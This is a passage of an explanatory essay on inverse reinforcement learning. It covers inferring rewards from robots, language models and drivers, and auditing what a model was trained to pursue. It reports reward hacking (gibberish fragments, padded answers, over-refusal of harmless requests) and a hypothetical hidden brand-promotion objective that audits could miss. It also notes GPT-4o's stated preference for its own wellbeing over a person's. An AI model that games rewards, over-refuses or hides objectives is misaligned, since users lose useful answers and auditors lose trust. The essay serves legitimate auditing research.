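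| What the observer assumes | Optimal policies still correct | Full ranking still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | If the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only if the mistake is in $\beta$ |
| Perfect optimisation | No mistake is harmless | No mistake is harmless |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition | Only if the mistake is in the weight on entropy |

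A wrong $\beta$ doesn't affect predictions if the observer estimates both charges, because $\beta$ multiplies every reward by the same factor and the estimates can scale to offset the error. Suppose the robot has a $\beta$ of 0.5, a flower penalty of 4 and a step charge of 1, and the observer sees its choices with both 5-step and 7-step detours. An observer who wrongly assumes a $\beta$ of 1 estimates a flower penalty of 2 and a step charge of 0.5, which are half their true values. The predicted chance that the robot takes a 9-step detour is still correct, at 27%. Fixing the step charge at 1 prevents the two estimates from scaling together. That restriction helped with an underdetermined reward, but it makes the estimate more sensitive to a mistake in $\beta$.

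Other mistakes can leave the optimal policy correct but distort the ranking of the other policies. Suppose the robot picks the better route on 60% of trips however much is at stake, and passes a tulip bed with a penalty of 3 and a rose bed with a penalty of 30. An observer who assumes noisy choice with a $\beta$ of 1 infers a penalty of about 2.4 for each. Under the inferred reward, the best policy is still to spare both beds, but a robot that can spare only one has no reason to spare the roses over the tulips.

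Mistakes about the dynamics or the discount factor are more serious, because under all three models they can make even the optimal policy wrong. For example, suppose the robot's $\beta$ is 1 and its $w$ is 3, but its map wrongly shows the 5-step detour as 7 steps long. It then takes the detour on only 27% of trips. An observer who assumes the map is correct infers a $w$ of 1 and concludes that crossing is better, although the detour is better by 1. Similarly, a robot that optimises perfectly, with a $w$ of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, crosses the bed, and an observer who ignores discounting concludes that $w$ is at most 2.

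Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the dynamics or the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5, half its maximum. This is a worst-case result. Its proof uses the same ambiguities as the results on transfer to new environments, so it includes rewards that few observers would consider plausible.

Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also reverse the inferred reward if the agent is nearly indifferent. With a $\beta$ of 1, a robot that gains 0.01 from the detour takes it on 50.25% of trips, and one that loses 0.01 takes it on 49.75%. The theorem about such errors relies on rewards close to zero, so assuming that the agent's preferences have a minimum strength can avoid the problem.

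### How quickly the error grows

Hong and colleagues study how the error in the reward depends on the error in the choice model. They measure the difference between two choice models by their KL divergence, which is zero when each action has the same probability under both models and increases as the probabilities differ more.

The first result from Hong and colleagues is pessimistic. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press an accelerator, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed choice model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This holds for any record of choices and any assumed choice model. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. If the record contains only one choice, the number 1,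 the observer will infer a preference for high numbers, even though the interval is so narrow that the person's choice model is almost the same as the assumed one. Such an example requires the bias to fall exactly on the actions in the record, and Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

Their second result gives a limit on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

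Here $\theta^{*}$ are the true reward weights, $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred ones, and $D$ is the average divergence between the two choice models in the states the agent visits. $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change. The bound on the squared error is proportional to $D$, so cutting $D$ to a quarter of its value halves the bound on the error itself.

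The limit holds only if both choice models are *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, once increasing a weight has made an action less attractive, increasing it further must never make the action more attractive. This condition can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid where going up is best when the weight is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

The garden satisfies the condition if $w$ is between 0 and 6. Suppose again that the true values are $\beta = 0.5$ and $w = 4$, the observer assumes $\beta = 1$, and the step charge is fixed. Then $c$ is about 0.018 and $D$ is about 0.083, so the formula allows an error of about 3 in $w$, while the actual error is 1.

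The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. But with five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula gives a maximum divergence of 500, about 6,000 times the figure in the garden. Most of the evidence that small mistakes are tolerable therefore comes from their experiments.

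In the first set, a simulated person crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal whose value, 3, the observer had to infer. The person could settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The researchers made the person underestimate this risk or discount the future too heavily, while the observer assumed noisy choice without these biases. In the second set, a pilot who misjudged the engines played a moon-landing game, and the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from how the pilot flew. In both sets, small divergences produced small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

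The researchers then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads that were off to one side. They trained a network to imitate these people and used it as the demonstrator. When they moved the observer's choice model in stages from near-optimal play towards the network, the inferred position became more accurate, so a better model of people can improve the estimate. But the researchers could move the model in exactly the right direction because they had the network that produced the data, which an ordinary observer does not have.

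Each experiment also had only one unknown number in the reward, which removes most of the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate study. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two rewards with similar parameters can favour very different behaviour. The two sets of results are compatible, because a wrong choice model can do unlimited damage when any reward is possible but often does much less when only a few weights are unknown and the true reward fits that restriction.

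### Agents that are still learning

The choice models so far assume that the agent's policy stays the same while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that treats every early choice as a preference will infer the wrong tastes.

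The researchers first consider a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss per step, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as such a learner by predicting that its latest action is the best one. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the total reward lost by following these predictions exceeds the learner's total loss by at most 1. But the observer may learn nothing else about the reward. A learner that always takes the same action has no regret whether it strongly prefers that action or values every action equally.

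The observer can infer more if the learner chooses noisily and its estimates of the rewards approach the true values. The observer can then calculate the rewards from how often the agent has taken each action so far, as in the garden. Suppose the robot's $\beta$ is 1 and it doesn't yet know about the flower penalty, $w$. It takes the detour on 12% of its first 20 trips, then learns that $w$ is 3 and takes the detour on 73% of the rest. After 100 trips it has taken the detour 61% of the time, so the observer estimates that $w$ is 2.4. After 1,000 trips the estimate is 2.9, because the early trips are only a small share of the record.

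Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this approach works in general for such learners. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over that square root. The observer must know $\beta$, and the guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent rarely takes some of the actions. The paper contains no experiments, but Hong and colleagues tested something similar in the moon-landing game with pilots whose training they had stopped early. The error in the inferred position again grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

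### Checks to run

An observer can start by fitting the same record under several choice models and comparing their predictions. The models below all match the robot's 73% with the 5-step detour. The last one assumes that the robot picks the better route except for random slips on 27% of trips, with a flower penalty of 5, one of many values that would fit:

| Choice model | 5-step detour | 7-step detour | 9-step detour |
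|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice, $\beta$ = 1, $w$ = 3 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Noisy choice, $\beta$ = 0.5, $w$ = 4 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Best route with random slips, $w$ = 5 | 73% | 73% | 27% |

The 7-step detour is the most useful test because all three models make different predictions for it. With the 9-step detour, the observer can't tell the second and third models apart. The observer can rely on any prediction that all the plausible models share, as with rewards that fit equally well.

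The next check is to look for patterns in the errors that remain after fitting. Suppose the robot really has a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a $w$ of 4, and the observer records 100 trips with each detour but assumes a $\beta$ of 1. The best-fitting $w$ is 4, which is correct, but the predicted rates are 88%, 50% and 12%, while the observed rates are close to 73%, 50% and 27%. The gaps of 15 percentage points are more than four times the standard error, and their pattern shows that the robot responds less to the length of the detour than the model predicts. Plotting the errors over time is also useful. For the robot that learned about the flowers after 20 trips, a model with a fixed policy predicts far too many detours at the start and too few later.

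A robot that minimises the opposite reward would pass both of these checks, because its behaviour is identical. To rule it out, the observer needs choices where the agent's preference is already known. If the robot's step charge is known to be 1, the observer can offer it two paths without flowers, one of 3 steps and one of 4. A robot with a $\beta$ of 1 takes the shorter path on 73% of trips, one with a $\beta$ of 0.5 takes it on 62%, and one that minimises its reward usually takes the longer path. For people, the observer could use choices that almost everyone would judge the same way, such as having more money rather than less. Alice's poker game shows that even a choice like this can mislead the observer, so using several is safer.

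The "known" preference is itself an assumption, because a trained robot may not have learned the step charge its engineers used in training, in which case this test would give a misleading $\beta$. Skalse and Abate recommend combining inferred rewards with other sources of data, and the stakeholders' recorded comparisons could be one such source when the agent is a stakeholder.

Finally, the observer should check what the agent believes about its environment, because a mistake about those beliefs can lead to a wrong reward estimate under any standard choice model. Engineers can inspect a robot's map, and a resident can say how long they think the detour is. In the earlier example, the robot's map showed the detour as 7 steps instead of 5. Refitting the model to the robot's 27% detour rate with the length on the map gives the correct flower penalty of 3.

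## Inferring what a language model was trained to pursue

A chatbot can answer a prompt in a practically unlimited number of ways, whereas the delivery robot had only two routes. Researchers who apply IRL to a chatbot usually treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action, after which the task ends. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this avoids assumptions about what happens over a longer exchange. It also removes the discount factor and the transition dynamics, which caused much of the difficulty in the garden example. Both are needed again when a model works as an agent and takes many steps towards a goal.

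Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further with a reward. An observer who has both versions can also give them the same prompts and compare their answers. The differences are evidence of what the later training rewarded.

### The reward behind a change in the answers

RLHF usually includes a penalty for departing from the old model, which helps to keep the answers fluent. For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the old model's probability of giving the answer $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the new model's. Training then looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

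$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. (Papers usually call this weight $\beta$, but it works in the opposite direction to the $\beta$ of the noisy choice model, so a different letter is clearer here.)

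To find the best $\pi$, multiply each of the old model's probabilities by $e^{R/\lambda}$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_R(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the training objective turns the objective into $\lambda\ln Z(x)$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_R$. Training can't affect the first part, and a divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes when $\pi$ equals $\pi_R$. For a model trained to this optimum, the reward is therefore

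$$R(x,y)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\lambda\ln Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is $\lambda$ times the log ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the old model gave every answer the same probability, $\pi_R$ would be the noisy choice model with $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their tulips died, and it has three possible answers:

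| Answer | Old model | New model | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite explanation | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| Rude explanation | 40% | 4% | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Refusal to answer | 10% | 16% | 1.6 | 0.47 |

When $\lambda = 1$, a polite explanation and a refusal have the same reward, which is 2.77 higher than the reward for a rude explanation.

### What the ratio leaves out

The new model explains politely five times as often as it refuses, but the inferred reward is the same for both responses because the old model already favoured polite explanations by the same ratio. The log ratio therefore measures only how training changed the model's behaviour, and leaves out the tendencies the model already had.

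This matters if someone uses the inferred reward to train a different model. Suppose the other model starts out refusing 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly between polite and rude explanations. Training it on this reward, with the same penalty, makes it refuse 74% of the time and explain politely 25% of the time. The training nearly eliminates rude explanations but doesn't transfer the first model's helpfulness.

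An observer could compare the new model with a much earlier version to capture more of its training. At the extreme, the observer could treat every string of text as equally likely before training. The reward would then cover everything the model has learned, but most of it would concern which strings are good English.

The term that depends only on the prompt is also unknown. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question about tulips doesn't change the probability of any answer. An observer can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but can't tell whether a good answer about tulips earns more than a good answer about tax. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the only ambiguity left under its version of the model, which in effect sets $\lambda$ to 1. If $\lambda$ is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too.

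The derivation assumes that training reached its optimum. If training stops early or explores too little, the log ratio gives the reward for which the new model is optimal, which can differ from the training reward. An auditor may care more about the inferred reward, because it describes the model that people will use.

The relation may even be useful for models trained without an explicit reward. Developers often fine-tune a model to copy good answers, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, this is equivalent to a form of IRL. The paper also recovers a reward for each token (a word or part of a word) from the fine-tuned model.

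Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can calculate the log ratio. But the ratio only restates those probabilities, much as the logarithm of the robot's policy fitted its behaviour without any terms for flowers or steps. To get a reward function that people can inspect and edit, researchers fit a separate one to the models' answers and then check how much it has captured.

### Recovering a reward for civil language

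Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to avoid toxic (rude or abusive) text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then inferred a reward with a maximum-margin method, which fitted a weighted sum of the model's internal features to score non-toxic text above toxic text. The method applied an extra penalty when toxic text scored higher.

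The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, measured against the sentences' labels. Both scored slightly higher than the training reward. The inferred rewards are therefore good toxicity detectors, but because their scores differ from the training reward's, they must disagree with it on some sentences.

An appendix reports weaker results for the smaller model. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, the reward inferred from it correctly classified 99% of the non-toxic sentences but only half of the toxic ones, an accuracy of 75%. The inferred reward also barely changed when the researchers deleted an insult from the end of a complaint about a Wikipedia page. It rose from 1.37 to 1.39, while the training reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13.

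Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the saved rewards performed about equally well but scored text quite differently. Some mostly penalised toxicity, while others mostly rewarded its absence. They see this as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. It is also the familiar problem of an underdetermined reward, so developers have to choose between versions using their own preferences.

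They then trained the original models again, this time on the inferred rewards. The table shows how likely each model was to produce toxic text on a standard set of prompts:

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before toxicity training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Trained on the classifier | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Trained on a reward inferred from a poorly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

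For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the classifier. The result for the larger model is weak evidence, because the classifier had barely reduced that model's toxicity.

Given the log-ratio relation, we would expect the result in the last row. In the failed training runs, the models' toxicity hardly changed, so the answers before and after training contained almost no information about the reward. The reward inferred from the smaller of these models labelled every sentence non-toxic. An observer should therefore check that training changed the model's behaviour before trying to infer the reward.

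The study's main weakness as a test of auditing is that the researchers sorted the examples by toxicity before fitting the reward. The sorting specified the property in advance, so the method's success doesn't show that it could discover an unknown one.

### Keeping a range of rewards

Bou and colleagues, some of whom worked on the previous study, made the uncertainty explicit. They trained six models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters against a toxicity classifier, and collected a short continuation of each prompt from each model before and after training. They again modelled the reward as a weighted sum of text features. They assumed that the trained model's continuation was the preferred one in each pair, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to update a probability distribution over the weights.

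They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. For the largest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed in every round, and the inferred reward became better at distinguishing the new model's answers from the old one's.

The researchers then trained the old Llama model on the average reward from each round. The round-one reward led to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what people wanted. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" and "Mcument?)", and it ended up more toxic than after training on the classifier. Rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did, and the published samples are mostly fluent.

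This is evidence that a reward can fit the data reasonably well and still be dangerous to train on. The round-one reward was fitted to only a fifth of the pairs, and training pushed the model towards whatever text that reward scored highly, including text unlike anything in the pairs. The distribution narrowed in later rounds, so the round-one estimate was the most uncertain, and that uncertainty was some warning of the danger.

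A narrow distribution doesn't guarantee a correct reward, though. The method treats the weights as independent, but data can constrain the relationship between two weights without determining either one, as happened with the step cost and the flower penalty. An approximation that ignores this relationship can still give precise estimates of both weights, and more pairs of the same kind would narrow those estimates without correcting them.

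Bou and colleagues also used the distribution to flag unfamiliar text. The uncertainty of a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the training examples. This is partly because both quantities grow with the squares of the text's features. Even so, an auditor can use the uncertainty to identify scores not to trust.

By the later rounds, the inferred reward predicted with near certainty which of two answers to a prompt came from the new model, but its classifications of single texts remained uncertain. The researchers attribute this uncertainty to ambiguity in the texts themselves. Another possible reason is that the method learns only from answers to the same prompt, which provide little information about how to compare answers to different prompts.

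The 2025 results all concern toxicity. The version published at the ICLR conference, *The Alignment Auditor* (2026), adds a test on helpfulness, a less clear-cut objective.

### Splitting the reward into readable parts

Beigi and colleagues worked with larger models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they collected one answer from the new model and four from the old one. They fitted the reward by training a separate network to score all five answers and use the scores to pick out the new model's answer.

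This game leads to the log ratio. If answer $i$ came from the new model and the rest from the old one, the probability of seeing that set of answers is $\pi(y_i\mid x)$ times the old model's probability for each of the others. Dividing by the old model's probabilities for the whole set, which are the same whichever answer is the new one, leaves $\pi(y_i\mid x)/\pi_0(y_i\mid x)$. The chance that answer $i$ is the new model's is therefore

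$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

where $R$ is the log ratio, up to a constant for the prompt. In the tulip example, a player who sees one polite and one rude explanation should bet on the polite one with 94% confidence. A player who sees a polite explanation and a refusal can do no better than a coin toss. The method needs only samples of both models' answers, so it also works when their probabilities are hidden.

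To measure how well this works, the researchers trained language models on five existing reward models, covering general helpfulness and safety, and then tried to reconstruct each reward model. The main correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards is 0.89, and the rank correlations range from 0.81 to 0.89. The reconstructed and original rewards gave the same result in 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons.

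They also trained the old model again on each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to those of the model trained on the original reward 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model without building a separate reward, came slightly closer to the original. Copying a model's behaviour therefore doesn't require a reconstructed reward, which is valuable instead for what people can do with it afterwards.

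Beigi and colleagues used it to look for reward hacking. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the last step of their reward network is a weighted sum, the total reward equals the sum of each feature's contribution and a constant.

The researchers next collected answers that earned a high reward by exploiting a flaw, such as padded answers that scored well because the reward model favours length. For each feature, they compared its average contribution on these answers with its usual contribution. They flagged the feature if it raised the reward and the difference was more than two standard deviations. GPT-4o then described what the flagged features had in common. They flagged 22 features for the bias towards length, which covered wordy elaboration, repetition,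 unnecessary caveats and padded lists. They flagged 19 for a model that had become too cautious, and these responded to stock refusals, hedging and mentions of safety.

The combined contribution of the flagged features detected hacked answers fairly well. Beigi and colleagues report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random hacked answer above a random normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Across three kinds of hacking, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the training reward and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as measuring length. They also claim a precision above 90%, but their tables of results don't include that figure.

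### Four ways to repair the model

Splitting the reward into a clean part and a hacking part suggests several repairs. Suppose a padded answer earns 3 from the clean features and 2 from the hacking features, while a concise answer earns 3 and 0. The original reward favours the padded answer by 5 to 3. Beigi and colleagues tried four ways of retraining the model:

- Use only the clean part. The two answers then tie at 3.
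- Subtract the hacking part as a penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, the concise answer wins by 3 to 1.
- Maximise the clean part while keeping the average hacking part below a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original level. The penalty rises automatically whenever the model exceeds the ceiling.
- Have the model write 16 answers to each prompt, pick the best according to the penalised reward, discard it if its hacking part is still too high, and train the model to copy the rest. This needs no reinforcement learning and far less computing time.

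The table compares these repairs on three separate problems. In the first, the researchers trained a model on a proxy reward and judged it by another reward that they treated as correct. The second shows how often answers beat the alternatives of the same length, and the third how often a model refused harmless requests:

| Training | Proxy reward minus correct reward | Wins at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
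|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.86 | 50% | 23% |
| Original with a length penalty | 1.32 | 56% | 17% |
| Clean part only | 0.62 | 64% | 11% |
| Penalty on the hacking part | 0.41 | 67% | 8% |
| Ceiling on the hacking part | 0.45 | 69% | 9% |
| Copying the best of 16 answers | 0.71 | 72% | 12% |

All four repairs beat the standard remedies the researchers tried. The penalty did best on two of the problems, and it raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 89.8% to 91.2%. General abilities stayed within 3% of the original model's.

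The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already have noticed the problem and recognised enough cases of it. The flagged features then show what these cases have in common and make it possible to remove them. An unsuspected kind of hacking would stay in the clean part, and training on that part could even encourage it.

### When nobody knows the training reward

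In all three studies, the researchers could check their answers because they had chosen the training reward themselves. The reward in the first two was mostly a toxicity score, which a weighted sum of text features can approximate well. The reward models in *IR3* are more complicated, but each is a single fixed network. Outside these studies, developers may combine many rewards over several stages of training. The largest model in the studies also has only 8 billion parameters.

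An investigator who doesn't know the training reward can't calculate how well the inferred reward correlates with it, but can still test the inferred reward by training the old model on it. If the resulting model behaves similarly to the new model on the prompts tested, the inferred reward accounts for the change on those prompts.

The choice of prompts is critical in that case. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a chatbot to recommend one brand of fertiliser whenever someone asks about tulips. A sample of 50,000 general prompts might contain no questions about tulips, and the inferred reward would then pass every test without reflecting the preference for that brand, giving an auditor false reassurance. Work by Marks and colleagues on auditing language models for hidden objectives, cited in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), is closer to the problem a real auditor faces.

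### Asking the model what it prefers

Another approach uses the model's stated preferences and doesn't require the old model or the training reward. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, for many pairs drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. The researchers then fitted a *utility function* to the answers, which gives each outcome a number, much as a reward function does.

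Their model resembles Bradley-Terry but uses bell-shaped noise. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and its own amount of variation $\sigma$, and the model prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If a model's choices were haphazard, no set of utilities would predict them well. The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. The largest models also rarely went round in circles by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which happened in under 1% of the triples tested.

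Unlike the log ratio, these utilities can include preferences from any stage of training. Some of those preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

These *exchange rates* come from fitting a curve to the utility of each quantity $N$ of a good:

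$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

If two goods have the same $a$, equating their utilities gives an exchange rate of $e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$. With $a$ at 0.5, a utility difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and increasing the difference by another 0.35 doubles the rate. A small change in the answers can therefore change an exchange rate substantially while barely altering the ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from United States census data, and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73% to 91%. This shows that fine-tuning can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen standard. Because no real citizens took part, the experiment doesn't show that this standard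 reflects what the public wants.

### Do the stated preferences hold up?

Reviews of questionnaire studies have found that language models' apparent values are fragile, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes them as highly dependent on context. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that tiny changes in a user's wording can make a model switch between opposing views, although it also reports a stable core of values in advanced models. By contrast, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues inferred remained stable under rephrasing and translation into seven languages.

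In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change by asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The overall rankings of the 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

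Exchange rates, measured as the ratio between two outcomes' utilities, varied more. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise would produce some of this spread, because the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest. Noise is less likely to explain the changes in particular rankings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

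In a related test, where one model ranked countries on traits such as culture and democracy, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. This evidence better supports the criticism that a model's preferences depend on its task than the criticism that they depend on wording. An auditor should measure preferences in the settings where people will use the model, and give the ranking more weight than the exchange rates.

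A stable ranking might still have little influence on what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found some influence when they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But answering these questions still means choosing between outcomes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that earlier studies found substantial gaps between the preferences models state and those their decisions reveal.

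*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Utilities fitted for seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then did writing and translation tasks, with a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

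The tasks left room for improvement. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse. The models therefore varied the quality of their work in response to other parts of the prompt, but their own fitted utilities made no detectable difference.

This result also limits what researchers can conclude from the citizens' assembly experiment. Fine-tuning changed the model's answers to questions about which outcome it prefers. Researchers would have to observe the model writing, advising and acting on someone's behalf before and after fine-tuning to find out whether those behaviours changed too.

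## Predicting behaviour from the inferred reward and testing the prediction

An inferred reward should predict behaviour that nobody used to estimate it. Suppose a resident has estimated the delivery robot's flower penalty at 3, from trips with the 5-step detour, taking the cost of a step and $\beta$ to be 1. The resident can test the estimate as follows:

1. Before fitting, set some of the recorded trips aside.
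2. Compute the policy that the inferred reward implies. In the garden this takes one line of arithmetic, but in a large task someone has to train an agent on the reward.
3. Compare the policy's predictions with the trips set aside.
4. Change the garden, write down what the reward predicts, and then watch the robot.
5. Give the same tests to a model that imitates the robot's behaviour without any reward.

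The simplest imitator predicts that the robot will take the detour as often as it did on past trips, which was 73% of the time. The inferred reward also predicts 73%, so the two do equally well on the trips set aside for testing. If the detour grows to 7 steps, the inferred reward predicts 27%, while the imitator still predicts 73%.

Suppose the robot then takes the longer detour on 29 of 100 trips. We can score the two models by averaging the logarithm of the probability that each gave to the route the robot took, so scores nearer zero are better. The reward-based model scores −0.60. The imitator scores −1.02, which is worse than the −0.69 it would get by giving each route a probability of one half.

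Only the second test shows whether the resident has found a reward. In the original garden, every reward that fits the record predicts the same behaviour, even the logarithm of the robot's policy. Success on the trips set aside therefore shows only that the sample was large enough and that the robot's behaviour is stable. The second test has to change what the actions lead to, for example by making a detour longer. If the robot's choices are noisy, closing one of the routes is not enough, because the old frequencies already determine how often the robot will take the others.

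It also has to go beyond the imitator's experience. Rawat and Rust point out that economists can forecast some effects of a new policy without inferring anyone's preferences if similar policies have varied enough in the past. A resident with records of 5-, 7- and 9-step detours could draw a curve through the three rates and predict an 8-step detour about as well as any reward could.

Even when the true reward is known, comparing its values with those of the inferred reward cannot replace observing behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true one in the grid world where it was learned but gave significantly different values in another. In one unfamiliar setting, adding a second goal block distorted the learned reward's outputs, but the reward still produced a good policy. In another, the reward would have drawn an agent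 towards an object that destroys the goal.

### Taxi routes and Google Maps

The taxi study described earlier compared several ways of inferring a reward. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, added a comparison with an imitator. It fitted a reward to 80% of the trips and used it to predict the rest, given each trip's start and destination. The imitator was a Markov model, which predicts a driver's choice at a junction from what drivers did there when heading for the same part of the city.

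| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 62.5% | 30% |
| Fastest route | 72.5% | 44% |
| Inferred reward | 82.6% | 61% |

The imitator was much better at predicting single turns than whole routes. Over 55,725 decisions at junctions, its best version was right 86% of the time, while predictions from the inferred reward were right 91% of the time, or 93% with the time of day and traffic reports included. But errors add up along a route. If they were independent, a model with 86% accuracy would get ten turns in a row right about 23% of the time, and one with 93% accuracy about 49% of the time.

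The imitator became less accurate with more detail about the destination. It predicted 86% of turns when it treated the whole map as one destination, but only 59% when it divided the map into four million cells, because the record rarely included a driver at the same junction heading for the same cell. The reward model uses one set of road costs for all destinations, so it can plan a route between two points that no driver in the record had connected. If one road becomes congested, only that road's cost has to change.

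A new pair of endpoints is a mild change of environment, since the roads and the effect of each turn stay the same. The imitator was also a weak baseline because it could not use road features, such as speed or number of lanes, that the reward-based method could. Some of the gap may therefore come from those features rather than from the reward.

Ziebart and colleagues also used the reward to predict a driver's destination from the first part of the trip. After 10% of the trip, the average error was 6.7 km, compared with 7.7 km for an existing system built for this purpose. After 60%, the existing system was slightly better.

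*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), a far larger study, counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 39% of car trips. The baseline, the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 43%, and the inferred reward matched 50%. That is a 16% improvement relative to the baseline, the lower end of the 16 to 24% range quoted earlier. The upper end comes from mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller set of cities, where the baseline matched 45% of trips and the inferred reward matched 56%.

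Results for cars in nine test cities show where the gain came from:

| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| A separate adjustment for every road | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 50.3% |

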